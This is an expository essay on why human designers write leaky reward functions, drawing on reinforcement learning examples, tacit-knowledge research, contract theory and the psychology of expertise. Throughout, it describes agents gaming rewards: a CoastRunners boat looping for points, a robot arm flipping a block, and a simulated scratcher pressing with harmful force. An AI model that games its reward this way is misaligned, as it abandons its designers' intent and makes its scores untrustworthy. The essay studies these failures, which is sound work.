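# Why human designers write leaky reward functions

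## What a reward function is and how it comes to leak

A reward function scores a learning agent's behaviour. It assigns a number to each state the agent reaches, or to each action it takes in a state, and the agent learns by trial and error to collect a high total. This is called reinforcement learning. Engineers use it to train game-playing programs, simulated robots, experimental self-driving cars and large language models. In much of this work a person writes the reward function by hand, and what they write often differs from what they want. A reward function leaks when behaviour its designer would reject scores at least as well as the behaviour the designer intended.

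### States, actions and return

A state describes the situation at one moment: for a robot in a grid of cells, which cell it occupies and where the movable objects stand. In each state the agent takes an action, such as a step to the left, and the environment passes to a new state, sometimes with an element of chance. The agent's policy is its rule for choosing actions, and it assigns a probability to every action in every state. The sequence of states and actions in one run is a trajectory. Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023), in *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, write the discounted return of a trajectory τ as

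$$G(\tau)=\sum_{t=0}^{n}\gamma^{t}\,r(s_t,a_t,s_{t+1})$$

where r is the reward for taking action a at time t in state s and arriving in the next state. The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, shrinks rewards that come later. With γ at 0.99, a reward 100 steps away keeps about 37% of its value. With γ at 0.5, a reward only ten steps away keeps about a tenth of one per cent. Training searches for the policy with the highest expected return.

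Return is the sum of rewards over a run, which designers can easily forget when they look at one state at a time. Suppose a designer gives 100 for reaching a goal and 1 for a useful intermediate step. If the agent can repeat the intermediate step 200 times in a run, it earns 200 by doing so (ignoring discounting), more than the 100 for reaching the goal, even though each reward looks sensible on its own.

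### Why designers do not simply reward success

The true task metric is the measure the designer would use to judge the finished behaviour. It is often sparse, with a value of 1 if the agent succeeded and 0 otherwise. Using such a metric directly as the reward would match the designer's intention. Sutton and Barto recommend something close to this in their standard textbook, where they say the reward should convey what the agent should achieve but not how.

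A reward given only for completing the task can be hard to learn from. An untrained robot arm that has to put one block on top of another moves more or less at random, so it almost never succeeds. Run after run returns 0, which gives the learning algorithm no way to distinguish a near miss from a complete failure. Designers therefore substitute a denser reward, with points for reaching the block, touching it and lifting it. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) describes a trade-off between a dense reward, which is easy to optimise but may diverge from the intention, and a completion flag, which matches the intention but may be too sparse to learn from. According to the paper, expert designers still need a good deal of trial and error to make this choice. Designers also substitute rewards when they can't readily measure what they want. Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in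 *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, give the example of a recommender system whose engineers want to raise users' well-being but can't readily measure it, so they use clicks or watch time instead.

Adding rewards for intermediate steps so that the agent learns faster is called shaping. Ng, Harada and Russell showed in 1999 that designers can do this safely, without changing which policies are best, by rewarding the agent for changes in a "potential", a score attached to each state. The agent gains reward by moving towards the goal and loses the same amount by moving back, so, discounting aside, it gets nothing extra from going in a loop. Shaping by intuition has no such guarantee. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025), in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, recall a simulated bicycle from 1998 whose designers rewarded it for moving closer to its destination. It learned to circle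 the destination indefinitely instead of reaching it.

Marklund and colleagues illustrate the danger with a model that has three states. The agent spends most of its time in a common state worth 0. From there it can reach a stepping stone, where it loses 1, and then a goal worth some large number M, after which it returns to the common state. If M is 20 and each attempt to leave the common state succeeds one time in a hundred, an agent that always tries to move on averages about 0.19 per step. If the designer tries to encourage progress by rewarding the stepping stone with +1 instead of −1, that agent averages about 0.21, while an agent that stays on the stepping stone averages 1. Training therefore selects the agent that stays, whose true average is −1, the worst the task allows. The example requires that the agent cannot revisit the goal often and that it can stay at the stepping stone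 indefinitely. Marklund and colleagues prove their result only for this small model, though they expect the same problem wherever both conditions hold.

### What counts as a leak

The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) defines misspecification as any failure of the substitute reward to rank behaviours in the same order as the true objective. This is broader than a leak, which is a wrong ordering among the highest-ranked behaviours. If a reward function puts two bad behaviours in the wrong order but ranks both far below the intended one, the function is misspecified, though training may never be affected.

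*AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017), a set of test environments on small grids, includes a simple example with numbers. The agent earns 50 for reaching a goal cell and loses 1 for every step. A box stands in the way, and the agent can push it but not pull it, so a box in a corner stays there for good. The designers want the agent to leave the box where it can still be moved back. They keep a separate performance score, hidden from the agent, that deducts 10 for a box in a corner, but the reward has no term for the box. Suppose the direct route, which pushes the box into a corner, takes 5 steps, and the careful route takes 7.

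| Route | Steps | Reward as written | Score with the box penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shove the box into the corner | 5 | 45 | 35 |
| Go round and keep the box movable | 7 | 43 | 43 |

The written reward scores the shove 2 points higher than the careful route, although the designers would score it 8 points lower. The shove scores higher because it saves two steps and no term penalises shoving the box. The missing term would do no harm if the shortest route missed the box. An omitted constraint (a condition the designer wants met but did not write into the reward) becomes a leak only where some behaviour can break it without losing reward.

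The best-known case comes from the video game CoastRunners, described first-hand in OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016). Players race boats around a course, but the game awards points for hitting targets along the route and none directly for progress. OpenAI's researchers included the game in an internal benchmark of racing games and trained an agent on its score. The agent found an isolated lagoon where it could circle and repeatedly knock over three targets, timing each pass to when they reappeared. Although it caught fire, rammed other boats and went the wrong way, it scored on average 20 per cent more than human players. The researchers write that they had assumed the score would reflect the informal goal of finishing the race. That assumption holds well enough for people who want to win races, but the layout of the targets did not guarantee it for an agent trained on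 the score.

Leike and colleagues rebuilt the case as a grid in which the boat earns 3 points whenever it enters an arrow tile in the right direction. Stepping back and forth on one tile earns exactly as much as sailing round the track. Even a tie like this makes the reward function leaky, because the boat earns nothing extra for sailing the lap.

In *Specification gaming*, Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020) use the title phrase for this sort of behaviour, which satisfies the literal statement of an objective without achieving the intended outcome. "Reward hacking" often means the same thing. Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, object that both terms unfairly blame the agent for correctly optimising a flawed function. Their objection has force, and is one reason to distinguish the leak, which belongs to the reward function, from the gaming,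 which belongs to the behaviour. A leak can exist before any agent has learned anything. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* demonstrates this with HumanoidBench, a benchmark of simulated humanoid robots. After finding trained agents that earned high rewards for walking and crawling by making strange, flailing movements, the researchers wrote two policies by hand, one that hops while facing backwards and one that rocks in place. These earned about as much as the trained agents.

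### Four points at which a constraint drops out

Between wanting the box kept movable and having a term for it in the reward, the constraint can drop out at four points.

- The designer does not know it. Someone new to the environment may not realise that the agent cannot pull a box out of a corner. The list of things an action might disturb has no natural end (a difficulty related to the frame problem in artificial intelligence), so every designer is ignorant of part of it.
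- The designer knows it but does not think of it while writing. Picturing only the intended solution does its damage here: a designer who imagines the agent walking round the box has no occasion to ask what happens if it walks straight on. Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, start from the same observation, that designers may think of particular training scenarios and make sure the reward works in those. The impression that an incomplete list is complete acts at this point too, because it ends the search for further items early.
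- The designer thinks of it but sees no need to write it. Asking a colleague to fetch something from the next room does not require a clause about the furniture. Tacit assumptions of this kind serve well between people, and a designer may carry the habit over to a reward function, where an unstated condition counts for nothing.
- The designer writes it, but wrongly. Give the box penalty a value of −1 and the direct route still wins, by 44 to 43. Tuning by trial and error belongs mainly here, since the designer adjusts the numbers until one algorithm passes one test.

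The items on this list overlap. The designer may have considered a tacit assumption and thought it too obvious to state, or may never have noticed it. Krakovna and colleagues think the second is more likely, and write of details that "simply never occurred to the designer". Testing affects the numbers, and it can also reveal a constraint that was lost earlier, but only if the algorithm finds the behaviour that violates it while someone is watching.

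A reader of the finished reward function also cannot tell which of the first three happened, because a reward with no term for the box looks the same whether its designer was ignorant, distracted or trusting. Even the frank CoastRunners account leaves open whether someone considered that a boat might score without racing and dismissed the idea, or no one thought of it. Settling such questions requires observing designers at work or asking them soon afterwards.

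### Omission and misweighting

Constraints that drop out at the first three points leave a term missing. This is omission. The last point mostly produces misweighting, where every term is present and the numbers are wrong. (A designer can also write a term that measures the wrong thing. Pan and colleagues give the case of average vehicle speed standing in for commuting time.)

Most hand-written rewards are weighted sums, so for the agent, omitting a term is the same as giving it a weight of zero. The difference between omission and misweighting still matters to anyone studying the designer, because a penalty of −1 proves that the designer thought about the box, while a missing penalty doesn't show whether they did. The repairs differ as well. In the grid example, raising the box penalty from 1 to 3 closes the leak. If the penalty is missing, the designer can adjust only the goal reward and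 the step cost, and neither helps. A bigger goal reward raises the return of both routes equally, a step cost of zero produces a tie, and a bonus for each step would teach the agent to dawdle.

Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016) give the standard example of omission in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, where a robot earns reward only for moving a box across a room and knocks over a vase on the way. They point out that a penalty for the vase would be easy to add, but so would penalties for many other things in the room, and the designer would need those too. Krakovna and colleagues describe a subtler case, in which the designers specified only part of the outcome they wanted. The designers wanted a robot arm to place a red block on a blue one, and rewarded it for the height of the red block's bottom face. The arm flipped the red block over. A fuller specification would have required the red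 block's top face to be above its bottom face, and its bottom face to line up with the top of the blue block.

*A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* reports a policy for scratching a simulated patient's itch. The policy did well on the task reward, but at one point it pressed on the patient's arm with over 3 kilonewtons of force, enough to cause severe pain. It did poorly on the patient's preferences, which the simulator scores separately.

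It is hard to say whether omissions do more damage than wrong weights. Pan and colleagues deliberately built nine faulty rewards and trained agents of different sizes on them. Four of the rewards were misweighted, and in the researchers' summary, true performance fell for only one of these. It fell for both of the rewards that left a factor out altogether: one for a pandemic policy that ignored political cost, and one for an insulin policy that ignored the expense of treatment. But the sample is tiny, and one of the misweighted rewards marked as harmless in the summary, in an Atari game, did reduce true performance when training went on for longer. Since the researchers planted the faults themselves, the experiment also doesn't show how often designers make either kind.

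Studies of designers provide more direct evidence of misweighting than of omission. In a controlled study by Booth and colleagues, people trained in reinforcement learning wrote a reward function for an agent that was supposed to keep itself fed. They chose four numbers, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not. One participant's numbers made it optimal for the agent to drink water forever. This was a misweighting error, and the set-up allowed little else, because all four slots were provided and nobody could leave one out. Evidence about omission has to come from audits of published reward functions, which can establish that a term is missing but seldom why, and from psychology experiments whose participants were not writing rewards.

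## Tacit assumptions that designers do not write down

Designers leave some conditions out of a reward function because they take them for granted, as they would when asking a colleague for a favour. They could easily state some of these conditions if asked, but they may never be able to put others into words.

### Kinds of knowledge that go unsaid

The chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi started from the observation that "we can know more than we can tell". His example, which *Tacit Knowledge and Its Antonyms* quotes, is that people can pick out a familiar face among a million others but usually cannot say how. Later writers call this tacit knowledge. The same article points out that Polanyi's phrase could mean either that people cannot put some of their knowledge into words at a given moment, or that they never can. A designer can add the first kind of knowledge to a reward function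 once somebody has drawn it out of them, but cannot write down the second kind.

The sociologist Harry Collins, in *Analysing Tacit Knowledge*, sorts tacit knowledge by why it goes unsaid. Relational tacit knowledge is tacit "for no deep reason". Someone may be keeping a secret, or may not realise what the other person needs to hear. Somatic tacit knowledge is held in the body, like the ability to balance on a bicycle. Collective tacit knowledge belongs to a community, and people pick it up by living in it. Collins thinks people could in principle make the relational and somatic kinds explicit, but not the collective kind for the foreseeable future.

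Each kind of tacit assumption can lead a designer to leave something out of a reward function. Suppose an engineer rewards a warehouse robot for parcels delivered per hour. She knows that some parcels have to stay upright, and her omission of this condition is relational because she could write it in a line but doesn't realize she needs to.

A nurse knows by feel how hard to rub a patient's skin but can't give the force in newtons, so a designer who asks will be told "gently". The simulated itch-scratcher that pressed with over 3 kilonewtons broke a somatic constraint of this kind. With effort and a force sensor, somebody could turn "gently" into a number. Polanyi similarly calculated that to correct a lean, a cyclist must steer into a curve whose radius is proportional to the square of the speed divided by the angle of the lean. No cyclist can ride by this formula, though Collins thinks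 a robot with faster reactions might.

Some tacit assumptions are collective, such as local drivers' sense of when to let another driver merge. They know what is polite and what holds everyone up, but the answer differs between cities, and between a funeral procession and rush hour. If a designer gave a self-driving car one town's habits as a fixed rule, the rule would be wrong in the next town.

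Collins developed his ideas by watching scientists struggle to copy one another's work. In the 1970s he visited six of the seven British laboratories that were trying to build a new type of laser already working in laboratories in the United States. None of the scientists succeeded from written sources alone, and everyone who did succeed had also talked to someone who had already built the laser.

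*Tacit Knowledge, Trust, and the Q of Sapphire* (Collins, 2000) describes a Moscow group that had claimed for about twenty years that vibrations in sapphire crystals die away extremely slowly. The group reported a quality factor, the measure of this slowness, as high as 4 × 10⁸. Until the summer of 1999, nobody outside Moscow had measured more than about 5 × 10⁷. Physicists from Glasgow passed 10⁸ that June, after exchanging visits with the Moscow group. By watching their visitor, they had learned to hang the crystal on a very short thread and to keep varying the set-up for days before believing a reading. One of the Moscow group's publications did include a diagram with a short thread, but Collins notes that a reader could easily take it for a schematic drawing. Specialists writing for other specialists had therefore left out, or failed to stress, conditions that mattered a good deal to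 the result. Collins allows that some of this may have been deliberate or due to lack of space in journals.

*Tacit Knowledge and Its Antonyms* objects to part of this account. In the laser case, the length of one electrical lead mattered, but early builders kept it short only because they were copying a design with a short lead. Nobody knew the length was important, so it is odd to call it knowledge. The objection seems right, and the same distinction matters for rewards. Some constraints are in the designer's head, while others are met by existing practice without anyone having formulated them. A robot that does the job in a new way may break one of these unformulated constraints, which no interview with the designer would have revealed. Collins's idea of collective tacit knowledge is also disputed. *Taking the Collective Out of Tacit Knowledge* (2013) argues that his evidence concerns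 interaction between people and doesn't establish that a group holds knowledge as a group. A designer doesn't need to settle this dispute, since on either view people learn the norms of merging from other drivers.

Medicine offers a little evidence about how much tacit knowledge is relational, the kind that is easy to put into words. *A Clinical Perspective on Tacit Knowledge and Its Varieties* describes a study in which Stephen Henry and his colleagues filmed doctors' appointments and then interviewed doctors and patients about the recordings. Most of the comments concerned things that people had merely failed to notice during the visit, which suggests that people can state a good deal once something prompts them. But an interview can only collect what people are able to say, so the method was bound to favour relational knowledge.

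### What a listener supplies

The philosopher Paul Grice explained in "Logic and Conversation" (1975) why speakers can leave so much out. Listeners assume that a speaker is cooperating, which under Grice's maxims means giving as much information as the purpose requires and no more, saying what they believe to be true, being relevant, and being clear. In one of his examples, a driver says that he is out of petrol and a passer-by answers that there is a garage round the corner. The driver concludes that the garage is open and has petrol to sell, although the passer-by said neither, because the remark would otherwise be useless.

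The "no more" in the first maxim matters here because people read extra meaning into a statement of the obvious. If a householder told a removal man to carry the boxes across the room and not to break the vase, the man might wonder whether the vase was unusually valuable, or whether he looked clumsy. Speakers are therefore right to leave the obvious out, and adults have practised this for decades before they write their first reward function.

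The psychologist Herbert Clark described the knowledge that makes this possible as common ground, which is what two people know and also know that they share, because they belong to the same community or have been through something together. In an experiment that Clark and Deanna Wilkes-Gibbs published in 1986, one person described twelve abstract figures so that a partner could put them in order, and each pair did this six times. The describer used about 41 words per figure in the first round and about 8 in the sixth. The partner helped by asking questions, proposing names and confirming that a description was good enough.

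A reward maximiser has no common ground with the designer to draw on, though an agent built on a language model may be a partial exception. Training also gives it no chance to ask what the designer meant, as a partner in conversation could.

### Contracts and the institutions that complete them

Lawyers and economists have worked on a similar problem for decades, and *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) applies their work to reward functions. It starts with the complete contingent contract, an enforceable agreement that fixes what the agent receives for every action in every state of the world. Such a contract would align the agent's interests with those of the principal, the person who hired them. A reward function that was correct for every state and action would do the same for a machine.

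Nobody writes complete contracts. For example, one party might agree to deliver 100 pounds of peas on Tuesday and the other to pay $200. Both assume, without writing it down, that the peas aren't due if a hurricane destroys the crop and that the money isn't due if the peas are rotten.

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield look for counterparts in reward design to the reasons economists give for gaps in contracts. People cannot think of every contingency, and finding and drafting more terms may not be worth the effort. Some terms are useless because no court could verify them, much as some rewards are useless because engineers do not know how to implement them. People also leave gaps on purpose, expecting to renegotiate when they know more, much as designers expect to revise a reward after a few training runs. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conclude that misspecified rewards are "routine, predictable,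 and largely unavoidable". *Societal Alignment Frameworks Can Improve LLM Alignment* (2025) applies the argument to language models, where a complete contract would need a correct reward for every possible input-output pair.

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield discuss the case of the robot and the vase by imagining a person hired on the robot's terms, which set a payment per box and don't mention vases. When a vase is in the way, the person walks round it. The written agreement is only part of the contract, because courts and custom add implied terms. Someone who broke the vase might have to pay for it, lose the job, get a bad reputation, or feel ashamed. Both parties know this when they make the agreement, so the employer can safely forget to mention vases, and the worker can rely on not having to finish the job if the employer locks the door.

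On this account, the employer's short contract is rational because institutions can supply the terms it leaves out. The designer's reward function is equally short, but no institutions fill its gaps. Writing the implied terms into the function is hard too, because they change with the circumstances. In one of Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield's variations on the story, the boxes hold medical equipment for trauma patients and nobody cares about the vase. In another, the vase is sacred to the patients, who believe that breaking it will make their recovery less likely. A fixed penalty for broken vases would be wrong in at least one of these cases.

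Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield add that designers often treat several tasks as one. "Get coffee" is really "get coffee and avoid harming the people in the break room". When only some of the tasks can be measured, rewarding those more strongly may worsen performance on the rest. Economists use this argument to support paying teachers a fixed salary, because a bonus for test scores would draw effort away from teaching that tests don't capture. In driving, speed is easier to reward than consideration for other drivers, so they suggest that a designer may need to reward speed less than would be best if speed were the only goal.

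All this is an argument by analogy. It explains why people who are used to contracts and conversation could leave things out without trouble, but Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield observed no designers, and the reasons they list for omissions include choosing to save effort as well as failing to notice something. An engineer who knows about the vase but decides that a reward term for it isn't worth the trouble has not made a tacit assumption.

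### The curse of knowledge

Designers can't choose which tacit assumptions to write down if they don't notice them when rereading a reward function. Psychologists have found that people are poor at a related task, judging how things look to someone who lacks their knowledge. The economists Colin Camerer, George Loewenstein and Martin Weber named this the curse of knowledge in 1989. In their experiments, when people who had seen companies' actual earnings tried to predict the forecasts of people who had not, their predictions were biased towards the actual earnings. Letting people trade on their judgements in a market roughly halved the bias.

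In the most famous demonstration, from her Stanford dissertation *The Rocky Road from Actions to Intentions* (1990), Elizabeth Newton asked people to tap the rhythm of a well-known song on a table while a listener tried to name it. Temple Law School's *Brain Lessons* reports that listeners identified three of 120 tapped songs, or 2.5%, while the tappers had predicted 50%. The usual explanation is that tappers hear the tune in their heads as they tap and cannot imagine the taps without it.

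Pamela Hinds tested something closer to working life in a 1999 article, "The Curse of Expertise". In her first study, experts, intermediate users and novices predicted how long novices would take to complete a complex task. In the second, she controlled how much expertise people had, so the result could not simply reflect the sort of person who becomes an expert. In both studies, people with more expertise predicted less accurately, mainly because they underestimated the time, and techniques meant to correct this made little difference to them. People with intermediate expertise seemed to predict best.

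Newton never published the tapping study as a journal article, and although it is often retold, published repetitions of it are hard to find. Researchers have checked a related experiment more thoroughly. In 2007, Susan Birch and Paul Bloom reported that adults who knew where someone had moved an object were more inclined to think that its owner, who had been away, would look for it there. Rachel Ryskin and Sarah Brown-Schmidt ran seven experiments on the same effect, published in 2014, and estimated its true size at less than half of what Birch and Bloom had reported. The bias is probably real but small in some settings. The gap in Newton's study was huge in large part because tapping removes the melody, which leaves listeners with very little information to identify the song.

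None of these experiments tested reward design, but a designer rereading a reward function could plausibly make a mistake like the tapper's. "Reward for moving boxes" may bring to mind the whole scene of someone carrying boxes sensibly, so the line of code looks sufficient. However, a tapper misjudges what another person understands, whereas a designer has to notice that something is missing from a formula. The designer can also run the agent and watch what it does. The experiments do suggest that expertise in the task doesn't prevent such mistakes, and they give some reason to expect that it makes them more likely.

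### Reward as a message

Studies in which people train an agent by watching it and giving it rewards as it acts are closer to reward design. The trainers write no code, but their numerical rewards still go to a learning algorithm.

Bradley Knox and Peter Stone reported six experiments of this sort in a 2015 article and found that trainers tend to give more positive than negative reward. In tasks that end when the agent reaches a goal, this caused trouble for agents that gave much weight to future rewards. It created what Knox and Stone call positive circuits, sequences of steps that bring the agent back to where it started with a net gain in reward. Agents that gave most weight to the next reward did better. Making the tasks continue past the goal reduced the problem and in some cases solved it.

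In a 2015 paper, Mark Ho and colleagues had people train a virtual animal and compared two accounts of what trainers think they are doing when they give feedback. In the first, trainers treat the learner as something that collects reward, and choose amounts that make the right behaviour bring the most reward. In the second, trainers use each reward or punishment to comment on the latest action, and expect the learner to work out what they want. The second account fitted better, both when people judged single actions and when they trained a learner over time. The group reached the same conclusion in a longer series of experiments published in 2019.

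An invented example shows how feedback that is clear as a comment can fail as a source of income. A dog has to walk home along a path five steps long. The trainer gives 1 for each of the first four steps in the right direction and 10 for the last step, through the door, which ends the run. If the dog steps back, the trainer gives −0.5. Any listener would understand this. Now suppose that the dog steps forward and back for ever. Each round trip earns 1 − 0.5γ, where γ is the discount factor, and each trip counts for γ² times as much as the one before, so the return is

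$$G_{\text{loop}}=\frac{1-0.5\gamma}{1-\gamma^{2}}$$

Going straight home gives a return of 1 + γ + γ² + γ³ + 10γ⁴. The last row of the table uses a larger penalty for the step back.

| Discount factor | Penalty for a step back | Return for going straight home | Return for stepping forward and back for ever |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.5 | 13.5 | 25.4 |
| 0.9 | 0.5 | 10.0 | 2.9 |
| 0.99 | 1 | 13.5 | 0.5 |

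With γ at 0.99, the dog never goes home, because looping earns more than walking home once γ rises just above 0.98. This fits Knox and Stone's finding that short-sighted agents avoided the problem. Doubling the penalty from −0.5 to −1 also fixes it, because the dog then loses on the way back almost exactly what it gained on the way out. A trainer who thinks of rewards as comments has no reason to prefer one penalty to the other, since both mean "wrong way", but a reward maximiser responds only to the total reward.

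### Designers who know the machine is literal

Someone training a virtual dog may half expect it to understand as a real dog would. A programmer has less excuse, having learned that the agent maximises a sum of rewards and does not infer unstated intentions. Remembering this might keep designers from using rewards to comment on how good a state is, or from leaving out what any person would take for granted.

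The hungry-and-thirsty experiment by Booth and colleagues provides direct evidence that designers use rewards as comments. All 30 participants had done research with reinforcement learning or passed an in-depth course on it, and 17 were doctoral students. As they talked through their work, 83% described ranking the states from best to worst and assigning numbers to match. Only 30% mentioned that rewards add up over time, or that it matters how often the agent visits a state. Booth and colleagues consider this the main cause of the invalid reward functions in their study, and compare it with the short-sighted way Knox and Stone's non-experts gave rewards.

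The participant whose agent drank for ever reasoned that being neither hungry nor thirsty was best, being both was worst, and quenching thirst mattered more than sating hunger. The rewards were 1 for neither, 0.3 for hungry but not thirsty, −0.35 for thirsty but not hungry, and −1 for both. The ranking is quite sensible, but the agent counts as hungry in every step in which it has not just eaten, it cannot eat while thirsty, and it has a one in ten chance of becoming thirsty again at each step. In the smaller of the two grids that Booth and colleagues used, food and water can be nine steps apart.

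On a lucky trip, the agent reaches the food before it gets thirsty. It earns about 2.7 on the way (nine steps at 0.3) and about 10 from eating for ten steps, the average time before it gets thirsty again, then loses 9 on the walk back to the water. That makes 3.7 over 28 steps. If it had stayed by the water and kept drinking, it would have earned up to 8.4 in the same time, or roughly 4.8 if it still got thirsty in one step out of ten. Most trips of that length are not lucky, since the chance of walking nine steps without getting thirsty is about 39%.

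Another participant saw the danger but still made the error. This person said aloud that a positive reward for being hungry but not thirsty was "not the way to go", because the agent would collect it at the water instead of looking for food. Yet the reward function that Booth and colleagues report for the same participant gives 0.5 for that state, and when food and water are far apart, the best policy under it is to stay in that state.

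So even people who are trained in reinforcement learning and know the definition of return make the error of scoring states one at a time, at least in a one-hour session on a small puzzle. It is less clear whether these designers were communicating with the agent in Ho's sense, because ranking four states is also the easiest way to fill in four blanks, and a person could do it without imagining a listener. The experiment does not establish the psychological cause of the error.

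There is much less evidence on the other habit, leaving out the obvious. Booth's participants had nothing to leave out, and no experiment seems to have compared what programmers leave unsaid to a person with what they leave unsaid in a reward function. There are reasons to expect programmers to leave out less in a reward function. They are used to machines that do exactly what the code specifies, and anyone who has watched an agent exploit a gap will probably look for the next one. But knowing that the machine is literal helps only with conditions the designer is aware of, so it gives them a reason to write down the vase only if they have thought of it.

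Krakovna and colleagues give an example in which the whole difficulty is noticing the assumption. The designers of a traffic-optimising system may assume that the routing software has no bugs or security holes that a clever agent could find. They would be unlikely to mention this to a human traffic planner, and knowing that the optimiser takes its objective literally would not make them think of it.

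A fairly simple experiment could separate the two cases. Programmers would write instructions for the same household task twice, once for a hired helper and once as a reward function, and then go through a list of conditions, marking those they had wanted all along. If the reward function covered many more of the marked conditions than the note to the helper, then knowing that the instructions were for a machine would be leading programmers to state more of what they wanted. The marked conditions missing from both would show how much they leave out even with that knowledge.

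## Picturing only the intended solution

A designer has to imagine the vase breaking before they can add a penalty for breaking it. Designers may rarely imagine such things, because when they check a reward function, they mostly think of behaviours they want. If so, they can check a leaky reward function carefully and find nothing wrong with it.

### How a leaky reward passes its designer's check

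Suppose a library wants a robot to put returned books back on the shelves. The designer gives it one point each time it places a book in the right position. Before training, she asks herself what would earn a lot of points, and she thinks of working quickly, carrying several books at once and taking short routes between shelves. The library would welcome all three, so she concludes that the reward is safe.

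She has not considered that the robot could pull out a book that is already in place and put it back. If shelving a returned book takes a minute and this trick takes ten seconds, the robot earns 60 points an hour by shelving returned books and 360 by repeatedly removing and replacing the same book.

The designer's error was in option generation, the mental step that brings a few possible actions to mind before any is evaluated. She judged every behaviour on her list correctly, and would probably have judged the trick correctly too, since simple arithmetic shows that it earns more reward. But her own idea of a job well done had already limited which behaviours she thought of, so comparing them with the reward function could only reassure her.

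Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the risks of advanced AI, makes a more general version of this point in his essay *Anthropomorphic Optimism*. He describes the brain as a search process that produces solutions ranking high in a person's own preferences. Real problems have so many possible solutions that the brain has to skip nearly all of them. In his example, a tribe that expects a shortage might agree that each couple will have only one child. Nobody has to reject the idea that everyone should hop about on one leg, because it never comes up. Nor does anyone suggest having as many children as possible and then eating other people's daughters. But a process that ranks options by different criteria may settle on one that no human search would reach.

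Yudkowsky also claims that when someone challenges their prediction, people find a new reason why any machine would do what they had in mind. If they were openly reasoning "I would do it this way, so the machine will too", they should give up the conclusion on learning that the machine works differently. He suspects that this habit comes from politics, where people benefit from arguing sincerely that their own plan serves everybody else's goals. The essay offers no measurements for either claim and relies mainly on an example from biology.

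### Wade's beetles

Before 1966, some biologists believed that predators restrain their breeding to avoid exhausting their prey. But an animal that breeds freely leaves more descendants than its restrained neighbours, so restraint tends to disappear within a group. It can spread only through group selection, in which groups of restrained animals survive or multiply so much better than other groups that this makes up for the loss. Critics argued that the necessary conditions hardly ever occur in nature. Yudkowsky thinks the biologists predicted restraint because it is what a decent person would propose.

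The biologist Michael J. Wade later created group selection artificially with flour beetles. Yudkowsky writes in *The Tragedy of Group Selectionism* that Wade repeatedly selected populations with few adults, and that the adults evolved to eat eggs and larvae, "especially female larvae", rather than restrain their breeding.

If that is right, the experiment closely resembles a leaky reward function. Wade's criterion was the number of adults, which can be low either because a population lays few eggs or because it eats them.

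Wade's own report is more complicated. In *Group selections among laboratory populations of Tribolium*, Wade (1976) selected for both large and small adult populations every 37 days, and kept a control series in which selection operated only within populations. The selected populations diverged from the controls within three or four generations. Wade attributed the differences partly to changes in fecundity, developmental time, body weight and cannibalism rates. Cannibalism was therefore only part of the response, and Wade's summary does not single out female larvae. Fecundity concerns how many eggs the beetles lay, so some of the response may have been quite close to the restraint that the earlier biologists had expected.

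Cannibalism was also not new in these beetles. *Priority determines Tribolium competitive outcome in a food-limited environment* mentions, in discussing why its populations grew slowly, that *Tribolium* adults are known to eat eggs. In *Physiological Bases of Genetic Differences in Cannibalism Behavior*, Giray, Luyten and colleagues (2001) studied strains of a related species whose high and low rates of cannibalism had stayed distinct for over two decades without selection. Anyone who bred flour beetles for a living would probably have thought of egg-eating straight away, so what a person fails to imagine depends on what they know as well as on what they like.

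Biologists also disagree about whether such experiments count against group selection. According to Prosocial World's *Truth and Reconciliation for Group Selection*, Wade's student Charles Goodnight reviewed the laboratory experiments and concluded that group selection had been effective in every one. His finding doesn't show that the old belief about predators was right, because an experimenter can select among groups far more strongly than nature usually does.

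The beetles illustrate that a population can meet a simple criterion in several ways, including unpleasant ones, but they are weak evidence about psychology. Yudkowsky infers what the biologists were thinking from the fact that they wrongly expected restraint, when they may have made an ordinary mistake about how selection works.

### Five reasons for missing the alternative

*Missing the weird alternative*, a page from Arbital, a website that explained ideas about AI alignment, divides the hypothesis into five parts. It uses U for the goal someone proposes to give a machine and V for what people actually value. The proposer believes the best way to achieve U is a policy π₁, which also does well on V. Someone else then points out a policy π₀ that achieves more U and much less V. For the library robot, U is the number of points, π₁ is shelving books diligently, and π₀ is handling one book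 all day.

The historical cases on the Arbital page, which it calls "alleged", concern speculative machines. In a 2009 talk, the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed that an AI should maximise its gains in compressing sensory data, which he thought would motivate art and science. Yudkowsky objected that the AI could build objects that emit an encrypted stream of ones or zeros and then reveal the key, which would suddenly make the data very compressible. Others proposed training a machine on pictures of smiling faces so that it would make people happy. Yudkowsky objected that it could instead fill the universe with tiny molecular smiley faces.

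Yudkowsky's explanation for why designers picture only the intended solution is that people do not search among policies they would dislike. Someone trying to open a stuck jar, for example, does not think of dynamite. Another explanation is that people do not search among weird policies, meaning those that break generalisations from ordinary experience. Few problems in human life have been solved with tiny molecular objects, so people do not think of such a solution, whether or not they would welcome it.

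On the third explanation, the designer never searches for other ways to earn the reward. The designer notices that shelving books earns points and concludes that a robot that maximizes points will shelve books. This mistakes a policy that earns points for the one that earns the most. Arbital suggests that people may picture the machine as pursuing its goal like a hobby, content with a reasonable amount, when it takes whichever action brings the most. It adds that the people in its cases seem more likely to have never looked for alternatives than to have looked and found none.

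The last two explanations concern why people resist the alternative once someone has pointed it out. People used to persuading others that they would benefit from a convenient plan may treat a rival plan as an opponent's argument and look for faults in it. They may also hear the objection as an attack on the goal itself. Arbital calls this the apple pie problem. Someone told that a universe containing nothing but apple pie would be worth little may reply that apple pie is good.

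These explanations suggest different remedies. A designer who never looked for other solutions only needs to be asked "what would score higher?", but one whose mind skips unwelcome behaviours could ask herself that question and still think of none.

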